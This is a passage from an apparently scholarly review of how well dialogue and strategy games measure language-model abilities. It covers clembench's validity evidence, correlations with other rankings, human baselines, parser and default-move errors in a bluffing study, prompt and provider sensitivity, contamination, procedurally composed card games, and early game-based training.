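Weak evidence of validity is common among language model benchmarks, not just those based on games. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences, with 29 experts coding the papers. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52).

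Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the ability, measure only that ability, and justify the connection between the ability and its measurement. One of their main concerns is that about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required structured answers, which can themselves be hard for a model to produce. They suggest testing this skill separately and allowing retries. Clembench does better than most here, because it reports the percentage played separately from the quality score and some games allow reprompts. It also has a human baseline, which 32.4% of the reviewed papers had, and comparisons with other benchmarks, which 35.2% had.

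Beyer and colleagues list clemscores to two decimal places without margins of error, which is a statistical weakness. When they created new instances in 2024, the ranking of models stayed similar, which they took as a sign that they were testing the games and not just particular instances. This is good evidence of reliability, but a game that consistently ranked models by their ability to follow a format would still be a poor test of understanding.

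### Agreement with other rankings

Beyer and colleagues looked for convergent validity by comparing the May 2024 clembench ranking with rankings from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), which uses user votes, and HELM, a large collection of tests with stored answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau ($\tau$), the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the two rankings agree on a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs.

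| Compared with | Shared models | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 30 | 0.65 | about 83% |
| HELM | 18 | 0.39 | about 70% |

They conclude that clembench comes closer to results from interaction with people, even though it runs without them. This may be right, but the difference between the two correlations is less certain than it looks. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. The comparisons also involve different sets of models, and a correlation tends to be lower when the models are closer in quality.

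The larger problem is that good models tend to be good at most things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The average Spearman correlation between two tasks was 0.64, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.46 if the scores are roughly normally distributed. By this measure, clembench agrees with HELM no better than one reasoning task agrees with another. Its agreement with Chatbot Arena is higher, but clembench averages over many games and Chatbot Arena over many votes, which reduces noise and should raise the correlation anyway.

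Some of this general agreement comes from size. When Kearns removed the effect of each model's parameter count, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. To find out what the tasks have in common, he used a latent factor model, a standard tool in psychology:

$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here $x$ contains a model's scores on all the tests, $f$ contains its unobserved abilities, $L$ describes how much each test depends on each ability, and $e$ is the error. If Taboo and Codenames test word knowledge and the drawing game doesn't, then one column of $L$ should have large entries for Taboo and Codenames and a small entry for the drawing game.

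In Kearns's data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Model size explained 47% of the variation in this factor, and he concludes that the "general ability" found by earlier researchers is mostly a proxy for size. That is a little strong, since size leaves more than half of the factor's variation unexplained. When he includes size in his model, two large factors (41% and 36%) replace the dominant one. But a version that left size out, and only allowed for a curved relationship between ability and score, split the variation almost identically (41% and 37%), so accounting for size can't be the main reason the dominant factor disappeared.

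HELM allows a rough check of whether general quality explains the games' agreement with Chatbot Arena. For clembench ($c$), Chatbot Arena ($a$) and HELM ($h$), the correlation that remains after taking HELM into account is

$$\tau_{ca \cdot h} = \frac{\tau_{ca} - \tau_{ch}\,\tau_{ah}}{\sqrt{(1-\tau_{ch}^2)(1-\tau_{ah}^2)}}.$$

Beyer and colleagues don't give the correlation between Chatbot Arena and HELM, but if it is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, the result lies between 0.56 and 0.62, only slightly below the original 0.65. So the games and the user votes probably both reflect something that HELM doesn't measure. This could be skill at conversation or a readiness to do what the prompt asks, which both users and game masters reward. Telling these apart would require fitting a factor model to the games themselves, and the clembench leaderboard has the kind of data needed.

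### Eight models, games and cognitive tests

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, tried to find out which abilities the games draw on. They tested eight open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Falcon families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They chose models that averaged above 70% on the instruction-following test IFEval, so that failures to follow the prompt would not dominate the results. The models played the seven original clembench games and took two question-answering tests: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard.

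Llama's 70-billion-parameter model outscored the 8-billion-parameter one by a much larger margin on private/shared, drawing and reference than on MMLU. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, did almost equally well on the question-answering tests but differed a lot in drawing, private/shared and the two assisted versions of Wordle. Momentè and colleagues conclude that games distinguish models better than question-answering tests do, and that size alone doesn't make a model good at games.

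Part of this advantage comes from comparing models by dividing one's score by the other's. If two models know the answers to 20% and 40% of a set of four-option questions and guess the rest, they would score about 40% and 55%. The ratio is about 1.4, although one model knows twice as much. In most of the games, guessing doesn't raise scores in this way. The game scores also combine the percentage played with the quality score, which widens the gaps. Separating models doesn't make a test valid, because it can separate them by an ability other than the intended one.

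For the second half of the study, Momentè and colleagues chose existing tests for particular cognitive abilities. For working memory, the model saw a series of letters and had to say whether each one matched the letter three places earlier. For emotional intelligence, it read a short, tense dialogue and rated the strength of four emotions that a character might feel. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or want, it answered questions such as whether Mary is likely to be aware that the crisps in a closed can are mouldy. Momentè and colleagues then calculated Kendall's tau between each of these tests and each game or question-answering test. They left out plain Wordle and drawing because the models had played them too badly. These are some of the results:

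| | Emotional intelligence | Theory of mind | Social reasoning | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private/shared | 0.98 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.69 |
| Reference | 0.62 | 0.25 | −0.33 | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.43 | 0.36 | −0.29 | 0.57 |

Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both kinds of test. Working memory and emotional intelligence had statistically significant correlations only with games, and theory of mind also seemed to correlate more strongly with games. Momentè and colleagues call their conclusions about social and emotional skills speculative.

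That caution is justified, because eight models make only 28 pairs. The correlation with working memory was 0.62 for private/shared, which counts as significant, and 0.50 for MMLU, which doesn't. Private/shared ranked 22 pairs in the same order as the memory test and five in the opposite order, while MMLU ranked 21 in the same order and seven in the opposite order. A difference of one or two pairs is too small to show that games need working memory and exams don't.

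Momentè and colleagues calculated 77 correlations between the 11 cognitive tests and the seven games and question-answering tests, and they report no correction for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about four correlations would be significant by chance even if nothing were related. Under the strictest common correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, a correlation would have to reach about 0.93 to be significant. The 0.98 correlation between private/shared and emotional intelligence exceeds that value, but the 0.62 for working memory does not.

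In private/shared, the game master repeatedly asks whether the partner knows something yet, which is almost the same as the theory-of-mind test's question about Mary and the crisps. If the game measured what its designers intended, its scores should correlate most strongly with scores on that test. Instead, they correlated almost perfectly with the ratings of emotions, and no more strongly with theory of mind than BIG-Bench Hard scores did. Wordle with a critic, a spelling game with an adviser, had a correlation of 0.69 with theory of mind. These results don't support the designers' account, but eight models are too few to refute it.

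It is also doubtful that the cognitive tests measure the same things in models as in people. In the memory test, a person has to hold the last three letters in mind, but a model can presumably look them up in the conversation. Momentè and colleagues warn that tests made for humans may not carry over to language models and recommend designing new ones for them. They also had every model answer directly, without working through problems step by step. This treated the models equally, but a model that can write notes to itself might need much less of whatever the memory test measures. The leading models of 2026 reason before they answer, so the pattern could look quite different for them.

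Another way to test whether two games need the same ability is to train a model on one and see whether it gets better at the other. Momentè and colleagues tried this in 2026 and found that training on some games improved play in others, while training on those others did not improve play in the first.

### Human players

People understand language, so their scores show how hard a game is for someone who has that ability. Beyer and colleagues produced these scores themselves by playing 10 to 15 episodes of each game in pairs. None of them played a game whose instances they had helped create. Every episode reached a regular end. The average quality score was 86.93, with 100 for reference, 95.2 for drawing, 80.5 for Taboo and 72 for Wordle.

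Schlangen and colleagues later described this as a user study with participants, but the players were researchers who knew the games well, and Beyer and colleagues call the result expert performance. The result is also based on few episodes, so a player with a true success rate of 82% in the reference game would still get 15 out of 15 about one time in twenty.

The average Wordle score of 72 is puzzling under the 2023 formula, which gives 100 points divided by the number of guesses. A player would have to find nearly half of the words on the first guess and the rest on the second, which nobody does without a clue. The designers corrected several scoring rules in 2024, so they presumably scored Wordle differently by then, which makes comparisons with 2023 averages less certain.

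In 2025, o3-mini averaged 82.23 on the same four games, 4.7 points below the designers. The designers played so few episodes that this is close to a tie. In 2026, GPT-5.4's average quality was at least 91.8, which is higher than the human average, although it comes from 14 games and the human scores cover only four. The 2024 claim that people are far better than any model at these games no longer holds.

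Passing the human average doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 understands English better than the researchers who played. They lost most of their points in Wordle and Taboo, though they surely knew the words. Wordle also takes luck and a good search strategy, and in Taboo needing a second clue halves the score, even if the first clue was sensible. Schlangen points out that conversations of this kind come easily to most people, so the games would be of little use for measuring human understanding. By that reasoning, fluent speakers lose points mostly for reasons other than their language ability. The reference and drawing games have less of this problem, because people got nearly everything right.

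### Haugeland's toy worlds

John Haugeland's objection to SHRDLU, the program that talked about toy blocks, applies to dialogue games too. He argued in 1985 that the tangled details of everyday life are what make common sense difficult, so a world without them does not approximate ours. He thought the blocks world resembled a playroom about as much as "a paper plane approximates a duck". Physicists, by contrast, can ignore friction because its effects are small and they can use theory to predict where those effects will appear and add them back later.

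Schlangen takes this as a warning that a game must not simplify away the real challenges. He treats the simplifications as design choices that can be reversed one at a time. A game can move from typed to spoken conversation, from a static world to a changing one, from a single round to repeated rounds in which partners get to know each other, or from fixed roles to roles that the players negotiate. Most of these steps demand more of some part of understanding. If two models do equally well in a simple game, the one that does better in a harder version ranks higher. The steps eventually lead to something like the household robot that helps to assemble furniture.

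This reply works only if the difficulties of real conversation can be separated and added back one by one, which Haugeland denied. Schlangen could respond that his approach would at least show where a model starts to fail. That depends on designers building the harder games, and the best-known clembench games are still near the simple end. In Taboo, for instance, two players with fixed roles type short messages in strict turns, and their partnership ends with the round.

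The objection is also somewhat weaker now than it was for SHRDLU, which had no information about anything beyond its blocks and could talk about nothing else. In Taboo, the target can be almost any word, and the describer may draw on any knowledge to explain it. Haugeland's point applies much better to the five-by-five grids. Even in Taboo, though, nothing depends on the outcome, and neither player has to work out what the other is trying to achieve.

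### Self-play and play with people

Many people who use these scores want to know how well a model would work with a person, but in self-play its partner is a copy of itself. Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, compared the two directly. They designed three tasks in which partners have to pool what they know to reach a good decision:

- In *assignment*, two conference organisers match eight reviewers with eight papers. Each organiser sees only about 40% of the scores for how well a reviewer fits a paper.
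- In *planning*, an assistant who knows a city puts together a visit to three places for a user with particular tastes and a budget.
- In *mediation*, an assistant finds flights for two travellers who want to arrive at about the same time. Each has a private calendar, and they can communicate only through the assistant.

The program knows the value of every possible decision, so it can score the result exactly. In planning and mediation, a decision with value $R$ earns

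$$\frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the values of the worst and best possible decisions. This measures how good a decision was, while a simple success rate would count a mediocre plan and an excellent one as equal.

Pairs of people held 409 conversations and earned about 90% of the maximum score in the assignment and planning games and nearly 100% in mediation. In another 77 conversations, a version of GPT-3 played the assistant with a human partner. These conversations took longer than those between people and led to worse decisions. When GPT-3 played both roles, the conversations were even longer and the decisions even worse.

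Lin and colleagues suggest that people partly made up for GPT-3's failures by volunteering information it should have asked for and steering the conversation back to the task. In self-play, the model also plays the user, so a weakness in either role lowers the score. If they are right, self-play underestimates how much a person and a model can achieve together. But scores from games with people would also hide how much of the work the person does. Many of the human players found GPT-3 frustrating because it invented flights and ignored requests, and the quality of the final decision doesn't reflect that frustration.

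In another test, GPT-3 took over conversations that two people had begun. In planning, it did better the more of the human conversation it received. In mediation, it did well compared with random choices, but extra human conversation made no difference. In assignment, it failed even when only the final proposal was missing. This was at least partly because it had trouble working out the best match from the information it had, so a better conversation partner could not have made it succeed.

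This evidence is old and comes from a single weak model. The same version of GPT-3 completed only 29% of its Taboo rounds in 2023. A model that needs less help would gain less from a human partner, and it could even do better with a copy of itself if copies understand each other's clues better than people do. With only one model, Lin and colleagues also couldn't test whether the models that do best in self-play are also the best partners for people, which is the question that matters most for a leaderboard.

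The scores' correlation of 0.65 with Chatbot Arena gives some reason to think that they often measure the abilities they are named for. However, Chatbot Arena records which answer people liked, and Lin and colleagues saw that an assistant can appear helpful while leading its partner to a poor decision. A more direct test would have several models play the same game instances with copies of themselves and with people, and then compare how the models rank in each case.

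## Errors that come from prompts, parsers and game design

A game can be a sensible test of an ability and still produce wrong scores because of a mistake in its prompt, program or scoring rules. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the program still prints an ordinary table of results. In the best-documented case, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026, *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*) had seven models play 1,855 games and published the results in March. They then compared the recorded moves with the models' raw answers and withdrew most of their main findings.

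### Empty answers that became moves

Each answer had a limit of 1,024 tokens, including hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5-mini reason at length before they answer, so they often reached the limit before writing a move. The program then received an empty answer and filled in a move of its own without reporting an error.

| Game | What the players do | What the program recorded for an unusable answer | Share of Kimi K2's moves that were unusable |
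|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Claim | Claim to hold a certain number, which may be a bluff, and decide which claims to challenge | Claim 1, challenge claims of 5 or more | 99.5% |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Exchange messages, then cooperate or defect | Defect | 78% |
| Sealed-bid auction | Bid for something whose value only they know | A bid of half the value | 89% |
| Say the Same Thing | Name words at the same time until both name the same one | Any word that a search pattern found | 83% |
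| Text-Dixit | Hint at one of six scenes and predict how confident the partner will be | Fixed values | 86% |

The program also generated 86% of the moves recorded for GPT-5-mini in Strategic Claim. Overall, 30% of the recorded moves in that game did not come from a model.

When Kimi K2 gave no answer, the game used a default move, so the model seemed to behave differently in each game. In Strategic Claim it appeared never to bluff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the default was to defect, which earns 5 points against a cooperative partner and leaves the partner with none. The other six models mostly cooperated, so Kimi K2 beat all of them every time, and the first version of the paper credited it with "strategic defection timing". In the auction the default bid was half the value, which is also the bid that game theory recommends, so Kimi K2 looked like a perfect bidder even though it hardly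 ever managed to bid. The MINDGAMES competition used "cooperate" as its default in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the same model would have looked trusting there.

In clembench, an unusable answer ends the episode and lowers the percentage played. Under this rule, Kimi K2's empty answers would have made it look bad at following instructions. That would also have been misleading, but the problem would have been visible. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, left no answer empty in 20 later games of Strategic Claim, so anyone comparing the two models would mistake the effect of the token limit for a change in behaviour.

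### How the silent models distorted other results

The defaults also changed the ratings of models that had answered properly. In Strategic Claim, these models won 82% to 100% of the available points against the silent ones, but 35% to 66% against each other. The easy wins raised their ratings by 43 to 176 points. The seven original ratings spanned 626 points, while the five that Pechon-Elkins and Chun kept after the audit spanned 136. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the invented defections lowered the other models' ratings by 116 to 144 points.

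The error also lowered GPT-5-mini's rating in Text-Dixit. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun excluded the invalid moves, the rating rose from 1679 to 2002, far ahead of every other model's.

The first version's most striking finding was a correlation of −0.95 between ratings in Text-Dixit and Strategic Claim, which suggested that models good at judging a partner's confidence are bad at bluffing and catching bluffs. Only four models had enough valid moves in both games to test this again. Their correlation was −0.98 with the original ratings but −0.36 with ratings based on valid games, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to +0.85. Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/24, or about 8%, and even a perfect pattern could not have reached the usual 5% threshold. These data therefore can't show whether the trade-off exists.

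The study had also tried to summarise each model's strategic skill in one number, λ. The formula assumes that a player chooses action $a$, with expected payoff $U(a)$, with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda U(a')}}.$$

At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and the higher λ is, the more reliably it picks the action with the highest payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi K2's λ of 1.10 was an artifact of the parser. The other six models all got a λ of practically 0, although they cooperated at least 85% of the time and so were not choosing at random. They consistently chose the action with the lower single-round payoff, which the formula cannot represent. In Strategic Claim, a single fixed bluff rate per model predicted new games at least as well as λ did. Pechon-Elkins and Chun no longer interpret λ as a measure of rationality.

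Better parsing cannot fully repair games that have already been played. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of whether models keep track of their opponents, points out that replacing a misread move afterwards doesn't change how the rest of the game went, so corrected versions need new runs. The audit has the same problem, because its corrected cooperation rates leave out the invented moves but still include real moves that models made in reply to them.

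Some projects handle unusable answers more carefully. In the coordination games of *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), the program asks once more and, if the second answer is also unusable, marks the round as failed and leaves it out of the statistics. The poker simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) retries up to 60 times before it stops with an error, and stores every attempt. However, it turns an illegal action into a call, or a fold if calling isn't allowed. In a study of risk-taking, this could make a model that attempts illegal raises look more cautious than it is.

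### The wrong target for bluffing

Strategic Claim also had a mathematical error. Each player gets a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to hold that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. A player who challenges a bluff gains 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges a true claim loses 2 points, and the other player gains 2.

If a share $p$ of claims are bluffs, a challenge earns on average

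$$4p - 2(1 - p) = 6p - 2,$$

which is zero at $p = 1/3$. When fewer than one claim in three is a bluff, challenging loses points, so opponents stop doing it and bluffing becomes safe. When more are bluffs, challenging pays and bluffing becomes expensive. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the claims that might be bluffs are therefore bluffs exactly one time in three.

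The first version of the paper described different payoffs, including only 3 points for catching a bluff. The challenger would then be indifferent when $3p - 2(1-p) = 0$, or at $p = 2/5$. From these payoffs Pechon-Elkins and Chun derived an approximate rule that a player with a low number $v$ (1, 2 or 3) should bluff with probability $2/(8-v)$. The average over the three low numbers was their target:

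$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{7} + \frac{2}{6} + \frac{2}{5}\right) \approx 0.340.$$

The models played a different game, in which both the prompts and the program gave 4 points for a caught bluff. For the audit, Pechon-Elkins and Chun solved the game as the program ran it. In the solution, players who hold a 1 or a 2 always bluff, and everyone else tells the truth. The bluff rate on low numbers is therefore $(1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3$, almost twice the old target.

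The solution is easy to check for a claim of 6. One player in six really holds a 6. Another one in six holds a 1, and half of these players claim 6, which adds 1/12. The share of bluffs among claims of 6 is

$$\frac{1/12}{1/12 + 1/6} = \frac{1}{3},$$

as the challenger's arithmetic requires.

The first version used the wrong target, yet it reported that the models' bluff rate came within 4% of that target in the later rounds. This agreement came from the parser's default moves. In rounds 9 and 10, models with low numbers gave 538 real answers, of which 277 (51.5%) were bluffs. The records also contained 268 default moves, none of which were bluffs, and counting them lowered the bluff rate to $277/806 \approx 0.344$, very close to 0.340. This rate is also close to 1/3, the equilibrium's bluff rate over all six numbers, which made the mistake easier to overlook. Without the defaults, the bluff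 rate moved between 0.48 and 0.64 over the game and did not settle near any of the targets.

Matching the correct average bluffing rate would not prove much either, because the rates for individual numbers can still be wrong. In the games against all opponents, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on 73% of its low numbers, fairly close to the correct 2/3. But it bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, whereas the solution is to always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3.

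### A game that could not rank anyone

In Say the Same Thing, two players start from different words and try to name the same word at the same moment. If they succeed in round $t$, both receive $100 + 5(20 - t)$ points. The rating program treated the player with more points as the winner, but the two always had the same number, so every game was a draw. Under the Elo formula used in the first version, a rating $R$ changes after each game to

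$$R + 32\,(S - E),$$

where $S$ is the result (0.5 for a draw) and $E$ is the expected result. All the models started at 1500, so $E$ was also 0.5 and no rating ever moved. The first version took the identical ratings as evidence that the models had trivially solved the game.

About 36% of the recorded words were fragments of unfinished answers. The second most common word that players "agreed" on was "word", in 62 games. In the 264 games without any fragments, 99.6% of pairs found a common word, and 63% did so in the first round. The game was too easy for these models, but the ratings would have been 1500 regardless of how well they played.

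Cooperative games can still be used to compare models if each pair is scored as a unit. In clembench's Taboo, both players win or lose together, but each model plays with a copy of itself and the benchmark compares the pairs. All the information is lost only when a shared result is converted into wins and losses between partners.

### New wording, different behaviour

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether the wording of the prompt affects bluffing. They wrote three descriptions of Strategic Claim with the same payoffs. The original talks about claims, bluffs and challenges, the formal one reads like an academic paper, and the minimal one gives little more than the payoffs. Two models each played ten games against themselves with every prompt. These are the corrected bluff rates on low numbers:

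| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Formal | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Minimal | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The first version reported a bluff rate of 0.000 for both models with both new prompts and wrongly concluded that rewording made them stop bluffing. The models had bluffed in most of those rounds. The new prompts did not save the game's history in the field that the analysis program read, so the program found no observations and reported zero instead of a missing value.

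Each corrected rate comes from about 100 moves, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points, far too small to explain the change in GPT-4o-mini. With the original prompt, Claude Haiku seems to bluff much more often, but with the other two prompts the models bluff about equally often. A study that reported only the first comparison would be describing a difference in how the models respond to one prompt.

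It is less clear which part of the text matters. Only the original prompt uses the word "bluff", and it includes an example of one. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini avoids bluffing when the prompt calls it that. But the new prompts also show the allowed claims in every round, such as "2 to 6", which makes it more obvious that a higher claim is possible. Testing the two explanations separately would require prompts that change one feature at a time.

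*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as showing that models' strategic choices vary with the game, the model, the framing of the prompt and the information they have about their opponents. Ranking models with a single prompt is fair in that they all receive the same text, but the ranking may apply only to that prompt.

### The same model through different services

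Even with identical prompts, a model's score can depend on the service that runs it. In 2024, Llama-3-70B's clemscore differed by five points between providers, and Bhavsar and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. They set the temperature to zero everywhere but could not control everything else. Providers may format the conversation differently or add their own instructions. Providers may also penalize repeated words, which could hurt performance in games where every answer must start with the same prefix. Another possible cause is the marker that ends a model's turn. A popular version of Llama 3 originally had the wrong marker, so the model kept writing after it should have stopped.

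Bhavsar and colleagues expect such turn-taking problems to affect mainly the percentage played. But Llama-3-70B's percentage played differed by only 2.4 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring providers, while its quality score differed by 5. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, the provider with the most completed episodes had the lowest quality score. This suggests that stop markers weren't the main cause of the differences, and that a provider can affect how well a model plays without making it break more rules.

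Compressing the weights had these effects on the clemscore:

| Model | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 19.99 | 20.54 | 11.75 |
| Command R+ | 24.94 | 25.53 | 19.48 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35.11 | 38.88 | 33.57 |

All three models scored slightly higher when compressed to 8 bits than uncompressed. Removing information from a model is unlikely to improve it, and Bhavsar and colleagues consider the likely reason to be that the compressed versions ran on different software. This may also have affected the 4-bit scores, but a loss of eight points for the smallest model and five for Command R+ is harder to attribute to software alone.

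### Known games and new instances

A model can also do well because it has seen the test before. Schlangen and colleagues publish the fixed instances of each clembench version and more than three gigabytes of transcripts from earlier runs. This lets others check the results, but a company collecting text from the web may train on the instances and transcripts.

Creating new game instances removes part of the risk that a model was trained on the test items. Clembench's programs can produce any number of new grids for the drawing game, while new Taboo cards take some manual work. For Wordle, the program draws new targets from an existing list, so a target may have appeared often in the model's training data as a Wordle answer.

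In 2024, Beyer and colleagues changed the instances and some of the rules, and the rankings before and after had a Kendall's tau of 0.71. This is the best evidence on whether memorised instances affected the rankings. Models that owed their places to memorisation should have dropped behind the others, but the order mostly held. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the top commercial models had scored around 60 in the earlier run and no open model had reached 20, so many pairs were never likely to change places. The instances and rules also changed together, so it is impossible to tell why some pairs did.

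A model's score can fall on new instances even if it never memorised the old ones. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 lost almost ten points between the two runs. It came out in the same month as the clembench code, so it can hardly have learned the old instances from that code. Harder instances or stricter rules are more likely reasons for the drop.

A high rank correlation also cannot rule out that the models know the *games*. There is plenty of advice online about Wordle and poker, and in the study of Nim in different languages, small models recited the known winning strategy. Such knowledge helps with both old and new instances and would leave the ranking the same. Whether it counts as contamination depends on what the test is for. Knowing how Taboo works doesn't spoil a test of vocabulary, but a model that recites the solution to Nim has given little evidence that it can work out a strategy.

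### Composing games that nobody has played

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tests strategy without memorised solutions by using a program that composes new two-player card games. Starting from a random number, the program combines betting rounds, auctions, hidden roles, card swaps and scoring rules. One game uses eight cards. Players who receive certain hands may peek at one of the opponent's cards, and later both players can peek again at a 50% risk of paying a chip. At the end, a pair of jacks adds 3 points to a hand and each king subtracts 3.

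Many random combinations make bad games. The program simulates each one with random players and rejects it if, for example, one seat wins more than 65% of the decided deals or some branch of the rules is never used. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 attempts, and Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 of these that differ from each other as much as possible. Twelve models played 40,412 matches. They played each deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so neither model could benefit from better cards.

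GPT-6 Astra ranked first, averaging 0.72 chips per game above the field, and Llama-3.3-70B came last at −2.56. The order of the leading models is uncertain because their margins of error overlap. Shadarevian and colleagues predicted how ten of the models would rank on ten new games before any of them had played. The predicted and actual rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.96. The only clear error was for Claude Fable 5.1, which came third instead of fifth and pushed two others down by one place. The ranking also held up reasonably well in ten games without betting (0.83) and in six games of other kinds, including a negotiation and a board game (0.66 to 0.88).

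New rules prevent a model from remembering the solution, but general experience with card games still helps, and Shadarevian and colleagues want to measure that kind of transfer. They also checked whether models succeeded by recognising poker, in which case the usual ranking should appear most clearly in the games closest to simple poker. A game's distance from poker made no noticeable difference once they accounted for its complexity.

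A model's score in a new game also still depends on its opponent. In one three-card game, GPT-6 Astra scored about one chip below average. In its written reasoning, Astra worked out the equilibrium, in which a player with a jack often bluffs. But Llama-3.3-70B called with a queen every time, and Astra lost six chips whenever it bluffed against Llama. Astra's overall result in this game could be chance, but the example shows why an equilibrium is a poor standard for judging play against a weak opponent.

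### Checking the rulebook against the code

In composed games, the written rules and the program can disagree without anyone noticing, because nobody has played the games for long enough. This can happen in established games too. The rules shown to both players in Text-Dixit promised each of them a point for a correct prediction, but the program gave the point only to the player who had made the prediction.

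Shadarevian and colleagues had eight language models compare all 50 rulebooks with the code, and also read the rulebooks themselves. They found that 34 rulebooks left out or misstated a detail, such as whether a prize card is random, but found no error in the code. Automatic checks later found one, which had affected about 1% of the matches.

In one of these checks, a language model reads only the rulebook and writes its own version of the game. A program then plays both versions and looks for differences. To test this check, Shadarevian and colleagues made changes to ten games. It caught 66 of the 68 harmful changes, such as a missing legal move or a cost charged one step late, and raised no alarms over harmless ones, such as new wording for the same rule. On the 50 real games, it raised 82 alarms. Most of them came from mistakes in the rebuilt version, so people still had to review each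 one.

The rulebook errors mattered little. Both players read the same text and each model played both seats, so no seat had an advantage. A model that guessed a missing rule correctly could still have benefited, so Shadarevian and colleagues replayed a sample of the games with the corrected text and code. No model moved by more than one rank.

Shadarevian and colleagues' parser picks a random legal move when it can't read an answer, and it records each case. This happened in at most 0.33% of any model's moves, and never for seven of the twelve models. An earlier version of the parser sometimes replaced a legal answer with a random move, and another early bug displayed some rulebooks incorrectly. The researchers replayed 45 of the affected matches and excluded 21, but they could not replay another 58 and kept the original results. Excluding those 58 would change no rating by more than about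 0.01 chips per game.

### Checks for a game test

Most of the faults in these cases would have shown up in a fairly simple check.

| Check | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| Save every raw answer and the reason it ended, and count empty and unfinished answers for each model and game | A token limit that silences models with long reasoning |
| Retry an unusable answer, then exclude the round or record a random move as random | A default move that looks like a strategy |
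| Report a missing value as missing | A bluff rate of 0.000 based on no observations |
| Calculate the ideal strategy from the payoffs in the code | The target of 0.340 instead of 2/3 |
| Make sure that two players in a ranked game can get different scores | Ratings that can't move from 1500 |
| Repeat part of the test with other wordings | A trait that a model shows with only one prompt |
| Run one model through two services and publish the settings | A five-point gap between copies of Llama-3-70B |
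| Predict the ranking on newly composed games, then play them | Success through memorised games |
| Rebuild the game from its rulebook and compare the two versions | Missing rules and errors in the code |

Designers can also run the whole test with two scripted players, one that always returns an empty answer and one that makes random legal moves. This takes almost no compute because neither player needs a language model. In the program that Pechon-Elkins and Chun used in February 2026, the empty player would have beaten every cooperative model in the Prisoner's Dilemma and made the ideal bid in every auction.

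## What training on games shows about the skills involved

If the games measure general abilities, a model that gets better at some of them should also improve at games it has never played, and perhaps at other tasks. If it improves only at the games it practised, the higher scores reflect that practice. Correlational evidence is harder to interpret because good models tend to do well at everything. Training experiments avoid this problem by comparing a model with its earlier version.

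Training that improves only the game practised is harder to interpret than training that also improves other games. If training on Taboo helps only with Taboo, the training was narrow, but the Taboo scores of untrained models may still be informative, just as an exam can be a fair test of students who haven't crammed past papers. Gains on unseen games are better evidence of a shared skill, as long as the games share more than an answer format.

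### How a game result becomes a training signal

In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the seven original clembench games. Since the game master already scores every episode, nobody had to judge the model's answers. The researchers compared three ways for the model to learn from the results.

In *imitation*, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the moves of players who succeeded. Horst and colleagues split about 2,100 successful episodes from clembench's public transcripts into roughly 7,100 examples. Success did not guarantee good play. In about 53% of the successful reference games from older versions, the describer had written "Filled as T", copied from the prompt, although none of the targets was T-shaped. Horst and colleagues replaced these games with newer ones.

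*Preference training* uses pairs of continuations that start from the same point, one from a successful episode and one from a failed one. Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $y^+$ the better continuation and $y^-$ the worse one. Direct preference optimisation, the method they used, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid h)}\right]\right),$$

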